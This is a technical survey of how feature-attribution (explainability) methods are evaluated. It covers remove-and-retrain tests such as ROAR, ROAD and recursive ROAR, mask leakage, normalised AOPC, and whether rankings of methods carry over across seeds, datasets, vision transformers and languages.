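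In this experiment, the replacement value mattered much more than the seed. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, the vision transformer's score at one seed rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 moved into first place. The ranking would have looked stable if they had varied only the seed.

The ranking compares network-method pairs, so it doesn't show whether two attribution methods keep their order when the same network is retrained. Jia and colleagues applied a second method, RISE, to all four networks, but only at one seed. RISE beat the other method on every network by 0.13 to 0.41, and a seed effect of 0.02 could hardly reverse that. Most comparisons between methods have smaller margins. Hase and colleagues had ten models per dataset, enough to count how often two methods swap places, but they report only averages over the models.

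## Retraining tests and the models they create

A deletion test usually feeds altered inputs to a model that has only ever seen intact ones. The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, avoids this by training new models on inputs altered in the same way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with these steps:

1. Train a network on the intact dataset and compute an attribution for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
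2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training until there are five networks, each with its own random initial weights, and average their accuracies.
5. Do the same for 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of pixels, and for every attribution method.

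Lower accuracy is better because it suggests that the attribution found the pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues also ran the test on a random ranking and on a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image. Neither uses the model, so any useful attribution method should beat both.

The case for retraining rests on a comparison by Hooker and colleagues. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5 per cent of them correctly. ResNet-50s trained on the altered images classified 63.53 per cent correctly, against 76.68 per cent for networks trained and tested on intact photographs. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first network may have failed more because the images were unfamiliar than because information was missing. The two causes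 are hard to separate completely, since a retrained network can also learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

### What beat a random ranking

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They made 540 altered datasets, including some for a variant of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700.

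Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals during the backward pass) did no better than random on any of the three datasets. SmoothGrad also did no better than random, although it needs 15 times as many gradient computations. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

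Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the network they explained, but they defend the test. If accuracy drops, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't, either the pixels were uninformative to the model or other pixels contain the same information. They test several removal levels because they expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of any redundant information is removed.

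They support this with an artificial dataset of 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. Hooker and colleagues tried the worst possible ranking, which removes the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it held until 75 per cent of the features had gone, which exposed the ranking as bad.

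However, the formula suggests that the original model was using the twelve "uninformative" features. Every feature also contains the shared noise $\eta$, and a linear model can use these twelve to subtract it. With just two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 even though $x_2$ alone contains no information about the label. So when accuracy falls after the twelve features are removed without retraining, the drop correctly reflects the model's use of them. Retraining lets a new model cancel the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features contain information about $z$, but gives the wrong answer about which ones the original model relied on.

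### What the new models can rely on

A new model can also switch to a feature that the original barely used. In the earlier linear model with two identical features, the weights only had to add up to 4, and one seed gave weights of 3 and 1. If an evaluator follows the correct attribution and retrains with the first feature set to zero throughout the data, the new model gives the second feature a weight of 4 and predicts perfectly. If the evaluator follows the reversed attribution and removes the second feature instead, the first feature gets the whole weight and the new model again predicts perfectly. ROAR therefore gives the correct attribution and its opposite the same score at this removal level, whereas deletion on the original model scored them 1.67 and 2.33.

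Jain and colleagues object that the retrained network is only a surrogate, so conclusions drawn from it may not hold for the network someone wants to explain. They measured how much retraining matters by training a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on images with half of the patches missing at random. This greatly changed how the ResNet responded to missing patches but had little effect on the vision transformer, for which they dropped the patches' tokens instead of blacking them out. An evaluator who can drop tokens may therefore be able to test the original network directly.

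Retraining also adds its own noise. Suppose the accuracy after explaining the model from seed $s$ and retraining with seed $r$ is

$$A_{sr} = \mu + u_s + v_{sr},$$

where $u_s$ comes from the explained model and $v_{sr}$ from the retrained one. With one explained model and $R$ retraining runs, the average accuracy has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{R}.$$

Hooker and colleagues took all the attributions for a dataset from a single stored network, so their five runs reduce only the second term. That term was small. The accuracy of 63.53 per cent had a margin of ±0.13, and the largest variance they report for any method on any dataset is 1.52 per cent. It is unknown how much the results would change if the attributions came from another network. A stable accuracy also doesn't mean that the five retrained networks rely on the same pixels, since they are underspecified too.

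### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can learn from the replaced pixels as well as from the remaining ones. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and the evaluator masks it. The retrained network can then infer the object's side from the position of the mask, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

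They describe this leakage using mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ for the altered image,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The right side has three terms: the information that the altered image adds once the mask is known, the information in the mask alone, and a correction for any information in the mask that is missing from the altered image. If the painted pixels can be identified from the altered image, the correction is zero and the mask's information counts in full. In the left-or-right task the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so the altered image still fully determines the answer.

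To see how much real masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10 without any pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a three-layer network to spot which pixels had been replaced by the mean colour, and it made almost no mistakes.

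Leakage raises accuracy whichever pixels the evaluator removes first, so it worsens a method's score under MoRF (most relevant first) and improves it under LeRF (least relevant first). This fits the results for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which ranked last among four variants of integrated gradients under MoRF and first under LeRF.

Their remedy is to make the mask harder to see. Noisy linear imputation sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in several ways and computed the rank correlations between the rankings:

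| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, under MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, under LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, so they dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

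Without retraining, ROAD tests the original model. The correlations show that its rankings are more consistent, but not that they are more correct. The eight methods are also all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. ROAD depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it as applicable only to images.

### Scores that improve when the map gets blurrier

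Song, Cha and Seo (2026) ask in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* whether a better ROAR score means that an attribution contains more information about the model. They start from the data processing inequality, which implies that a procedure that uses only the finished attribution map cannot add information about the model. If such a procedure improves the score, the improvement must have a cause other than added information about the model.

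They prove with a small example that a map containing no information about the model can get a better score in a retraining test. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. The original map highlights one of the two features with equal probability, depending on the model. Removing the highlighted feature leaves the first one in place half of the time, so the best retrained classifier is right in 75 per cent of cases. Replacing every map with a fixed one that always highlights the first feature lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, which is a better score. The proof shows only that this is possible, since a fixed map that always highlighted the second feature would have raised accuracy to 100 per cent.

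Song and colleagues tested whether simple processing tends to help in practice, using CIFAR-10, the street-number photographs of SVHN and the bird photographs of CUB-200. They took nine maps, including gradients, Grad-CAM and baselines such as random pixels, and either blurred each map or replaced each value with the largest one nearby (max-pooling). Removing 10, 30 and 50 per cent of pixels on each dataset gave 81 comparisons for each kind of processing, each averaged over five trials. Blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of the 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. Max-pooling lowered it in 74 under ROAR and 76 under ROAD.

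These counts give the direction of the change but not its size, which Song and colleagues say can be small. The 81 comparisons also share datasets and maps, so they are far from independent. An improvement after blurring may also be real, because blurring a noisy measurement may bring it closer to the truth even though it removes information.

Their comparison of two random rankings avoids that objection because neither uses the model at all. One removes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. The accuracies are for CUB-200, after retraining:

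| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR rates a randomly placed rectangle as a far better explanation than scattered random pixels. This weakens Hooker and colleagues' argument that a drop in accuracy very likely means the original model used the removed pixels. It may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in their experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Removing random regions of similar shape would be a fairer control for methods with compact maps, because they can beat scattered random pixels too easily.

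Song and colleagues measured blurriness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, which is low for blurry maps. Across the unprocessed maps, a straight-line fit on total variation alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. They recommend reporting total variation next to the score.

ROAD probably has the same bias because it fills gaps by averaging neighbouring pixels. Direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging them nearly restores an isolated pixel but can't restore the middle of a large hole. A scattered mask therefore removes less information than a compact one of the same size.

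### Attributions with a negative sign

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, try to explain why well-founded methods do no better than random under ROAR. They trace this to an assumption they call unrealistic, that removing the most important features leaves almost no information about the label in the data. An attribution describes what one model learned, and that model need not have used all the useful information in the data. A retrained model can learn from what remains, so an attribution can score poorly even if it describes the original model correctly.

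Negative attributions are one source of leftover information. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with large negative scores stay until the end. A negative score means that the feature lowered the probability of the predicted class, but the feature can still be relevant. Suppose that, without the visible fur, a network scores a photograph 2 for "husky", 0 for "wolf" and 0 for "teapot", and that the fur adds 1 to "husky" and 2 to "wolf". The probability of "husky" is then 0.79 without the fur and 0.71 with it. The fur correctly gets a negative attribution for "husky", because it favours "wolf" even more. ROAR leaves it in the image, where a retrained network can use it to tell a husky from a teapot.

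Ranking features by the absolute value of their attributions removes this problem. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the attributions alone, which also discards the sign, moved gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation from worse than random to slightly better than random. This gain was much smaller than the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared, so the sign explains only part of the pattern. The sign also doesn't explain the preference for blurry maps, since Song and colleagues mostly tested squared maps.

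Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test, keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. They compared gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets, removing 90 per cent of the features and running five repetitions. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random, and their order varied. Integrated gradients ranked first on STL10, a set of object photographs, and last on MNIST. When the test kept the top features, integrated gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

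They also propose a version in which the evaluator trains only the final layer of the explained network on the altered images and freezes the rest. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Freezing most of the network also limits how much the tested model can differ from the one that produced the attributions.

Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to score best, and they count the match between that expectation and their results as support for their tests. But the removal step uses integrated gradients' own reference input, which can give the method the same advantage as in a deletion test. They also explain poor results inconsistently. They blamed ROAR when integrated gradients did badly under it, but when the method did barely better than random under their own test, on a transformer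 trained on ImageNet, they blamed the method and suggested reasons why it might fail there.

Keeping the top features has two further weaknesses. Hooker and colleagues found that it hardly separated the methods. The shape of the mask can also still reveal the class, which here improves the score, so a method could score well because a new network can recognise the mask's outline.

### Recursive ROAR for text

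Text is often redundant. A reviewer who calls a film great may also say she really liked it, and a model needs only one of the two remarks. If the attribution correctly highlights "great" and the evaluator masks that word throughout the data, a retrained model can use "liked" instead.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this by masking the top 10 per cent of tokens, retraining, and computing new attributions from the retrained model before masking the next 10 per cent, and so on. Once the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method should highlight that word, and the next round removes it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, with a linear model's weights as the attribution, this recursive version matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

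They summarise the results by comparing two accuracy curves, $p(r)$ for the attribution method and $b(r)$ for random masking, where $r$ is the share of tokens masked:

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

The denominator is the area for a method that immediately reduces the model's performance to its level on fully masked text. Such a method would score 100 per cent, while a score of zero means no better than random. Madsen and colleagues point out that the area doesn't depend on the step size, but the curve does, because a smaller step means computing new attributions more often. When they masked one token at a time instead of 10 per cent, the results changed, though they report that the conclusions did not.

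The study covers four attribution methods, eight datasets and two kinds of model, with five seeds for each combination and 95 per cent confidence intervals. These are some of the RACU scores, in per cent, for RoBERTa. Anemia contains long medical records, IMDB contains film reviews, SNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and bAbI-3 is an artificial question-answering task.

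| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |
| IMDB | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 16.9 (13.9 to 18.0) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) |
| SNLI | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | 22.4 (10.0 to 38.3) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

On IMDB and SNLI the seeds barely matter, and the order of the three methods is clear. On Anemia the intervals overlap too much to establish any order from five seeds. The wide intervals on bAbI-3 probably reflect unstable training as well as unstable attributions, because RoBERTa's accuracy on the intact task was also uncertain, with an interval from 61 to 88 per cent.

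Recursive ROAR has its own form of leakage because Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for the correct label. Masking therefore removes the word "bad" from negative reviews that depend on it but may leave it in positive ones, so a retrained model can learn that the word indicates a positive review. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60 per cent of tokens were masked, which the researchers attribute to this leakage. They argue that the leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

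They also accept that their scores apply to an architecture trained on a task, not to any particular trained model. The intervals indicate what to expect from another training run. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursion but drops the retraining. It uses a model that has already learned to handle masked text, much as in Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training, and checks at each step that the masked input is still in distribution. The test then applies to one particular model and even to individual predictions.

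## Datasets and architectures

Researchers usually compare attribution methods on one or two datasets and a few networks, and readers then apply the best-scoring method to other data and networks. The ranking may not carry over, even when the evaluator keeps every setting the same, because the same setting can have a different effect on another dataset or architecture.

### Why a ranking may not carry over

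Replacing pixels with black removes nothing from a black background. Suppose a linear model takes a two-pixel image, with weight 3 on a background pixel and weight 2 on an object pixel. In a dataset of white digits on black, these pixels have values 0 and 1, so the output is 2. Saliency ranks the background pixel first because its weight is larger, but painting it black changes nothing, so the outputs before removal and after each step are 2, 2 and 0 (average 1.33). Gradient times input scores the pixels 0 and 2, so it removes the digit first and gets 2, 0 and 0 (average 0.67). With a white background, both pixels would equal 1, and the two methods would get the same score because both would remove the background pixel first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that the dataset's mean colour has a similar weakness,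 since it barely changes pixels that are already close to the mean.

Scores also depend on the size of the object in the image. Gevaert and colleagues follow an older convention and stop their deletion test after removing 15 per cent of the pixels. By then a distant bird may have disappeared, while a plate of food that fills the photograph has lost only a small part. The test therefore mostly checks whether a method finds the bird at all, whereas for the food it checks which part the method ranks highest. A method with coarse maps may find objects well but rank their parts badly.

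Datasets also differ in redundancy. If a network can recognise a husky by either its ears or the snow, its output stays high until both are removed. A method that highlights only the ears scores poorly on such photographs, but it could score well on photographs taken indoors, where the ears are the only clue.

Architectures differ in how they respond to missing features. Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer and showed that a test may separate good attributions from random ones on one network but not on another. The architecture also affects the attributions. Grad-CAM needs a layer whose features form a map of the image, and attention rollout needs a class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches for the final prediction. Many newer transformers have no class token.

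### Eight methods in 26 test cases

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured how well rankings carry over between convolutional networks and between datasets. They tested eight attribution methods: saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution (which passes only positive signals back through the network) and Guided Grad-CAM (guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM). These are the networks they explained:

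| Dataset | Networks |
|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite photographs) | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2, DenseNet-121 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| ImageNet (objects) | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |

For each of the 13 networks, the study removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), giving 26 test cases. In each case it ranked the methods by the area under the network's accuracy curve. It then computed rank correlations between cases, using only the three architectures tested on all of the first three datasets. It calls a correlation above 0.8 strong, one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and anything lower weak.

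| What changes between the two cases | What stays the same | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Dataset and removal order | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | Architecture and removal order | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | The trained network | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between architectures were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each removal order. Some methods ranked very differently depending on the architecture or dataset. Under MoRF on ImageNet, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well on VGG-19 trained on ImageNet but came third from last when the network was trained on Food-101.

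Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, the test that fills removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours. They used ResNet-18 on the aerial photographs and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each with both removal orders, which gave four cases. None of the six correlations between these cases was strong, and they conclude that ROAD does not make rankings consistent across datasets and models. But Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to make the two removal orders agree, and only two of the six comparisons test that on a single network. The other four change the dataset and the architecture together. Rong and colleagues' own correlation between the two orders without retraining, 0.58, would count as weak on this scale, so Duan and colleagues' result does not contradict theirs.

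### What eight methods and one seed can show

With only eight methods, a correlation between two rankings must be at least about 0.74 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level. This threshold falls within the range that Duan and colleagues call moderate. They show the correlations as colours in a chart rather than as numbers, so readers can't tell which of the moderate ones reach it.

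The 0.8 threshold for strong correlation is also demanding, because a single method can keep two rankings from reaching it. If one of eight methods drops from first place to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the squared differences in rank sum to 20 and the correlation is 0.76.

The correlation between two unrelated rankings would exceed 0.8 only about 1 per cent of the time, so 18 comparisons should produce about 0.2 such correlations by chance. Duan and colleagues found five between datasets and two between architectures. The rankings therefore seem related, but they change too much for a reader to assume that the best method on one dataset will be the best on another.

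The comparisons between architectures and datasets also include the effect of the training seed. Duan and colleagues use one trained network for each combination of dataset and architecture, and do not report retraining any of them with another seed. When the ranking on ResNet-18 differs from the ranking on VGG-19, part of the difference might also appear between two copies of ResNet-18 trained with different seeds. If the rankings on two such copies had a correlation of only 0.75, a correlation of 0.75 between ResNet-18 and VGG-19 would be no evidence that architecture matters. Training each network with a few seeds would show how much the rankings vary with the seed alone.

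Changing the dataset sometimes also changed the training procedure. Duan and colleagues trained the networks for the aerial photographs and Food-101 themselves but used pretrained ones for ImageNet. ImageNet appears in 12 of the 18 comparisons between datasets.

The nine comparisons between removal orders don't have these problems, because both rankings come from the same network and attributions. They are the clearest evidence in the study. The disagreement doesn't mean that either order is wrong, since MoRF depends mostly on the highest-ranked features and LeRF on the lowest-ranked ones.

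### Checkpoints from one training run

Duan and colleagues found much more stable rankings across checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). They tested ResNet-18 on the aerial photographs after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Under both removal orders, the ranking at epoch 200 differed in one place from the rankings at epochs 100 and 150, and slightly more from the ranking at epoch 50. If a difference in one place means that two neighbouring methods swapped, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.98.

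This does not show that rankings are stable across seeds. Checkpoints from one run share initial weights and early training, so they probably rely on similar features. Duan and colleagues also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If that curve covered all 200 epochs, the rate had fallen to about 15 per cent of its starting value by epoch 150, and the network could not have changed much after that. In the earlier linear example with two identical features, the difference between the weights is fixed at initialisation, so it would be the same at every checkpoint of a run, but another seed could reverse its sign.

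The checkpoints show that small differences in weights alone don't change the ranking, so an evaluator who stops training a little early or late will probably get the same top-ranked method.

### Fourteen methods on eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and ResNet18 for ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365. On the two simplest datasets, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric. On the three datasets of large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP beat random scores on some metrics, while DeepLIFT and two related methods beat them on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this is because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps and the others produce fine-grained ones.

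The most detailed comparison was between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several reference images and so takes longer to compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every metric. A developer who chose DeepSHAP because of its ImageNet results would therefore use more computing time on MNIST and get worse scores.

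Each of these three datasets has its own architecture, so the reversal could come from the data, the network or both. Comparisons within a group are better controlled. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have small colour images and a ResNet20, yet DeepLIFT and its relatives beat random scores on every metric for SVHN but only on some for CIFAR-10. However, each dataset had only one trained network, so the effect of the dataset can't be separated from that of the seed.

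Gevaert and colleagues recommend that developers run their own comparison on the data they care about. To save time, they also recommend computing only one removal order, because they found strong negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores. A negative correlation means the two orders agree, since good MoRF scores are low and good LeRF scores are high. This result seems to conflict with Duan and colleagues' because the two studies correlated different things. Gevaert and colleagues computed correlations across images for each method and then averaged over the methods, so their result means that an image with a good MoRF score tends to have a good LeRF score too. Duan and colleagues correlated rankings of methods and never got a correlation above 0.8, so an evaluator who drops one order may still rank a different method first.

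The same applies to their advice to choose one replacement value. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with a constant colour and with blur had a correlation of 0.87 across images. But Picard and colleagues' rankings of methods still changed a great deal with the replacement value.

### Vision transformers

Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most of their attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use some form of attention. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for every network. Two of the methods work only on the original kind of vision transformer, which leaves 11 to compare across all eight networks.

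Their main result concerns location rather than faithfulness. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Rankings by this measure had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box on 98 per cent of photographs with ResNet-50 but on only 55 per cent with one version of EfficientViT, for which a random point would fall inside slightly more often. An accurate attribution can fail this test if the network relies on the background.

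Nishankar and colleagues computed two faithfulness scores. One was faithfulness correlation, with 20 random subsets of 224 pixels per photograph. The other, called faithfulness estimate, removes pixels 448 at a time and correlates their attributions with the drops in output. They don't report how well rankings by these scores carry over, but it follows from their Friedman tests, which check whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the networks. For $k$ methods, $N$ networks and a test statistic $\chi^2$, the average rank correlation between two networks is

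$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}.$$

With 11 methods and 8 networks, this gives:

| Measure | $\chi^2$ | Average correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

The first row matches the reported value. By either faithfulness score, the ranking of methods on one network is a very poor guide to their ranking on another. Grad-CAM had the best faithfulness estimate on ResNet-50, saliency had the best on four of the other networks, and RISE had the best on the remaining three. Grad-CAM's score was 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT, a transformer that combines local and global attention.

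Nishankar and colleagues conclude that faithfulness correlation cannot separate the methods, because a Friedman test found no significant difference between them ($p = 0.57$). But the test would give the same result if the methods differed sharply on every network, in a different order each time. Sampling noise is a better argument for their conclusion. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated points has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores of individual photographs varied by 0.22 to 0.25, so nearly all of that variation could come from the random subsets. Averaging over 1,000 photographs should reduce this noise to about 0.007. The averages still ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, which is too wide for independent noise of that size, and the paper doesn't explain why. The methods may really differ on individual networks, or the errors may not be independent between photographs.

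Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it. This discards the signs of attributions from methods such as integrated gradients, and correlation scores depend on those signs. They used public networks with 9 to 88 million parameters and tested one trained copy of each, so the effect of architecture can't be separated from the effects of size, training procedure and seed. They acknowledge the problem with size.

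*HiLRP* (2026) reports similar results for 14 existing methods on 10 architectures. Every method failed on at least one family of networks, as measured by the pointing game, and average faithfulness correlations were again close to zero.

### Text models and languages

There is less evidence for text. *ICE* covers seven language models, four English datasets and six other languages, but compares only two attribution methods, attention weights and gradients. It can therefore show whether the better method changes between datasets or languages, but not how a ranking of more methods would change.

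*Contrast-CAT* (2025) offers some evidence that the same attribution method can score best across datasets and models. The paper introduces a method for text classifiers and reports that it did best across several datasets on models from DistilBERT to Llama-2. On DistilBERT, the method's AOPC under MoRF was on average 1.31 times that of the runner-up, a lead large enough that it could well hold on other datasets. However, the method's developers also chose the tests, and a stable winner doesn't show that the other methods kept their order.

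Changing the language can also change every method's scores. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compare translations instead of removing words. They compute attributions for an English sentence and its translation, match up the words, and take the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. They argue that a faithful method should highlight matching words. Across seven languages, this score rose with the model's accuracy in the language (a correlation of 0.83), and it was lower for Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the languages in which the models perform worst. But a model that performs poorly in Thai may use different words in the Thai sentence, and a faithful attribution would then differ from the English one.

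Zaman and Belinkov trained two multilingual models with three seeds each, so they could have separated the effect of the seed from that of the model. But their main results are averaged over both models and all seeds, and so don't show whether the ranking of methods changed with either.

### Why two models' raw scores are not comparable

All the correlations between cases above compare rankings of methods. Comparing the scores themselves raises another problem, because the best attainable score differs from model to model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with small models of four features, each equal to 1. They average the drop in output over all the removals. Removing the most important features first should give a high average (they call this comprehensiveness), and removing the least important first should give a low one (sufficiency). Trying every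 order of removal gives the lowest and highest averages that any attribution could get:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A perfect attribution for the model in the top row scores 0.75. For the model below it, an attribution that puts $x_3$ first but reverses the correct order of the other three has drops of 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.8. It scores higher than the perfect attribution because its model relies mostly on one feature. The last two rows show the effect of redundancy. When either of two features is enough, removing one changes nothing, and no attribution can score above 0.60.

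To correct for this, Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

The perfect attribution now gets 1 and the partly reversed one gets 0.82.

They applied this to eight attribution methods on twelve public text classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. To measure how much normalisation changed the rankings, they used Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

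| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A coefficient of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped places, and 0.25 means that more than a third did. The order of attribution methods within one model changed much less, but it can still change because normalisation gives more weight to inputs whose limits are close together. Suppose method A scores 0.05 higher than method B on an input whose limits are 0.1 apart, and 0.09 lower on an input whose limits are 0.9 apart. B has the higher raw average, but after normalisation A scores 0.5 higher on the first input and 0.1 lower on the second, so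 A has the higher average.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw scores between models. In one of them, Hase and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained on masked text. They searched for the tokens that gave the highest comprehensiveness score, and the score they reached was much lower on the models trained on masked text. Because the search tries to maximize the score directly, this drop suggests that the highest attainable score had fallen, so a lower score on these models need not mean a less faithful attribution. The same objection applies to Jia and colleagues' ranking of four networks by raw deletion scores.

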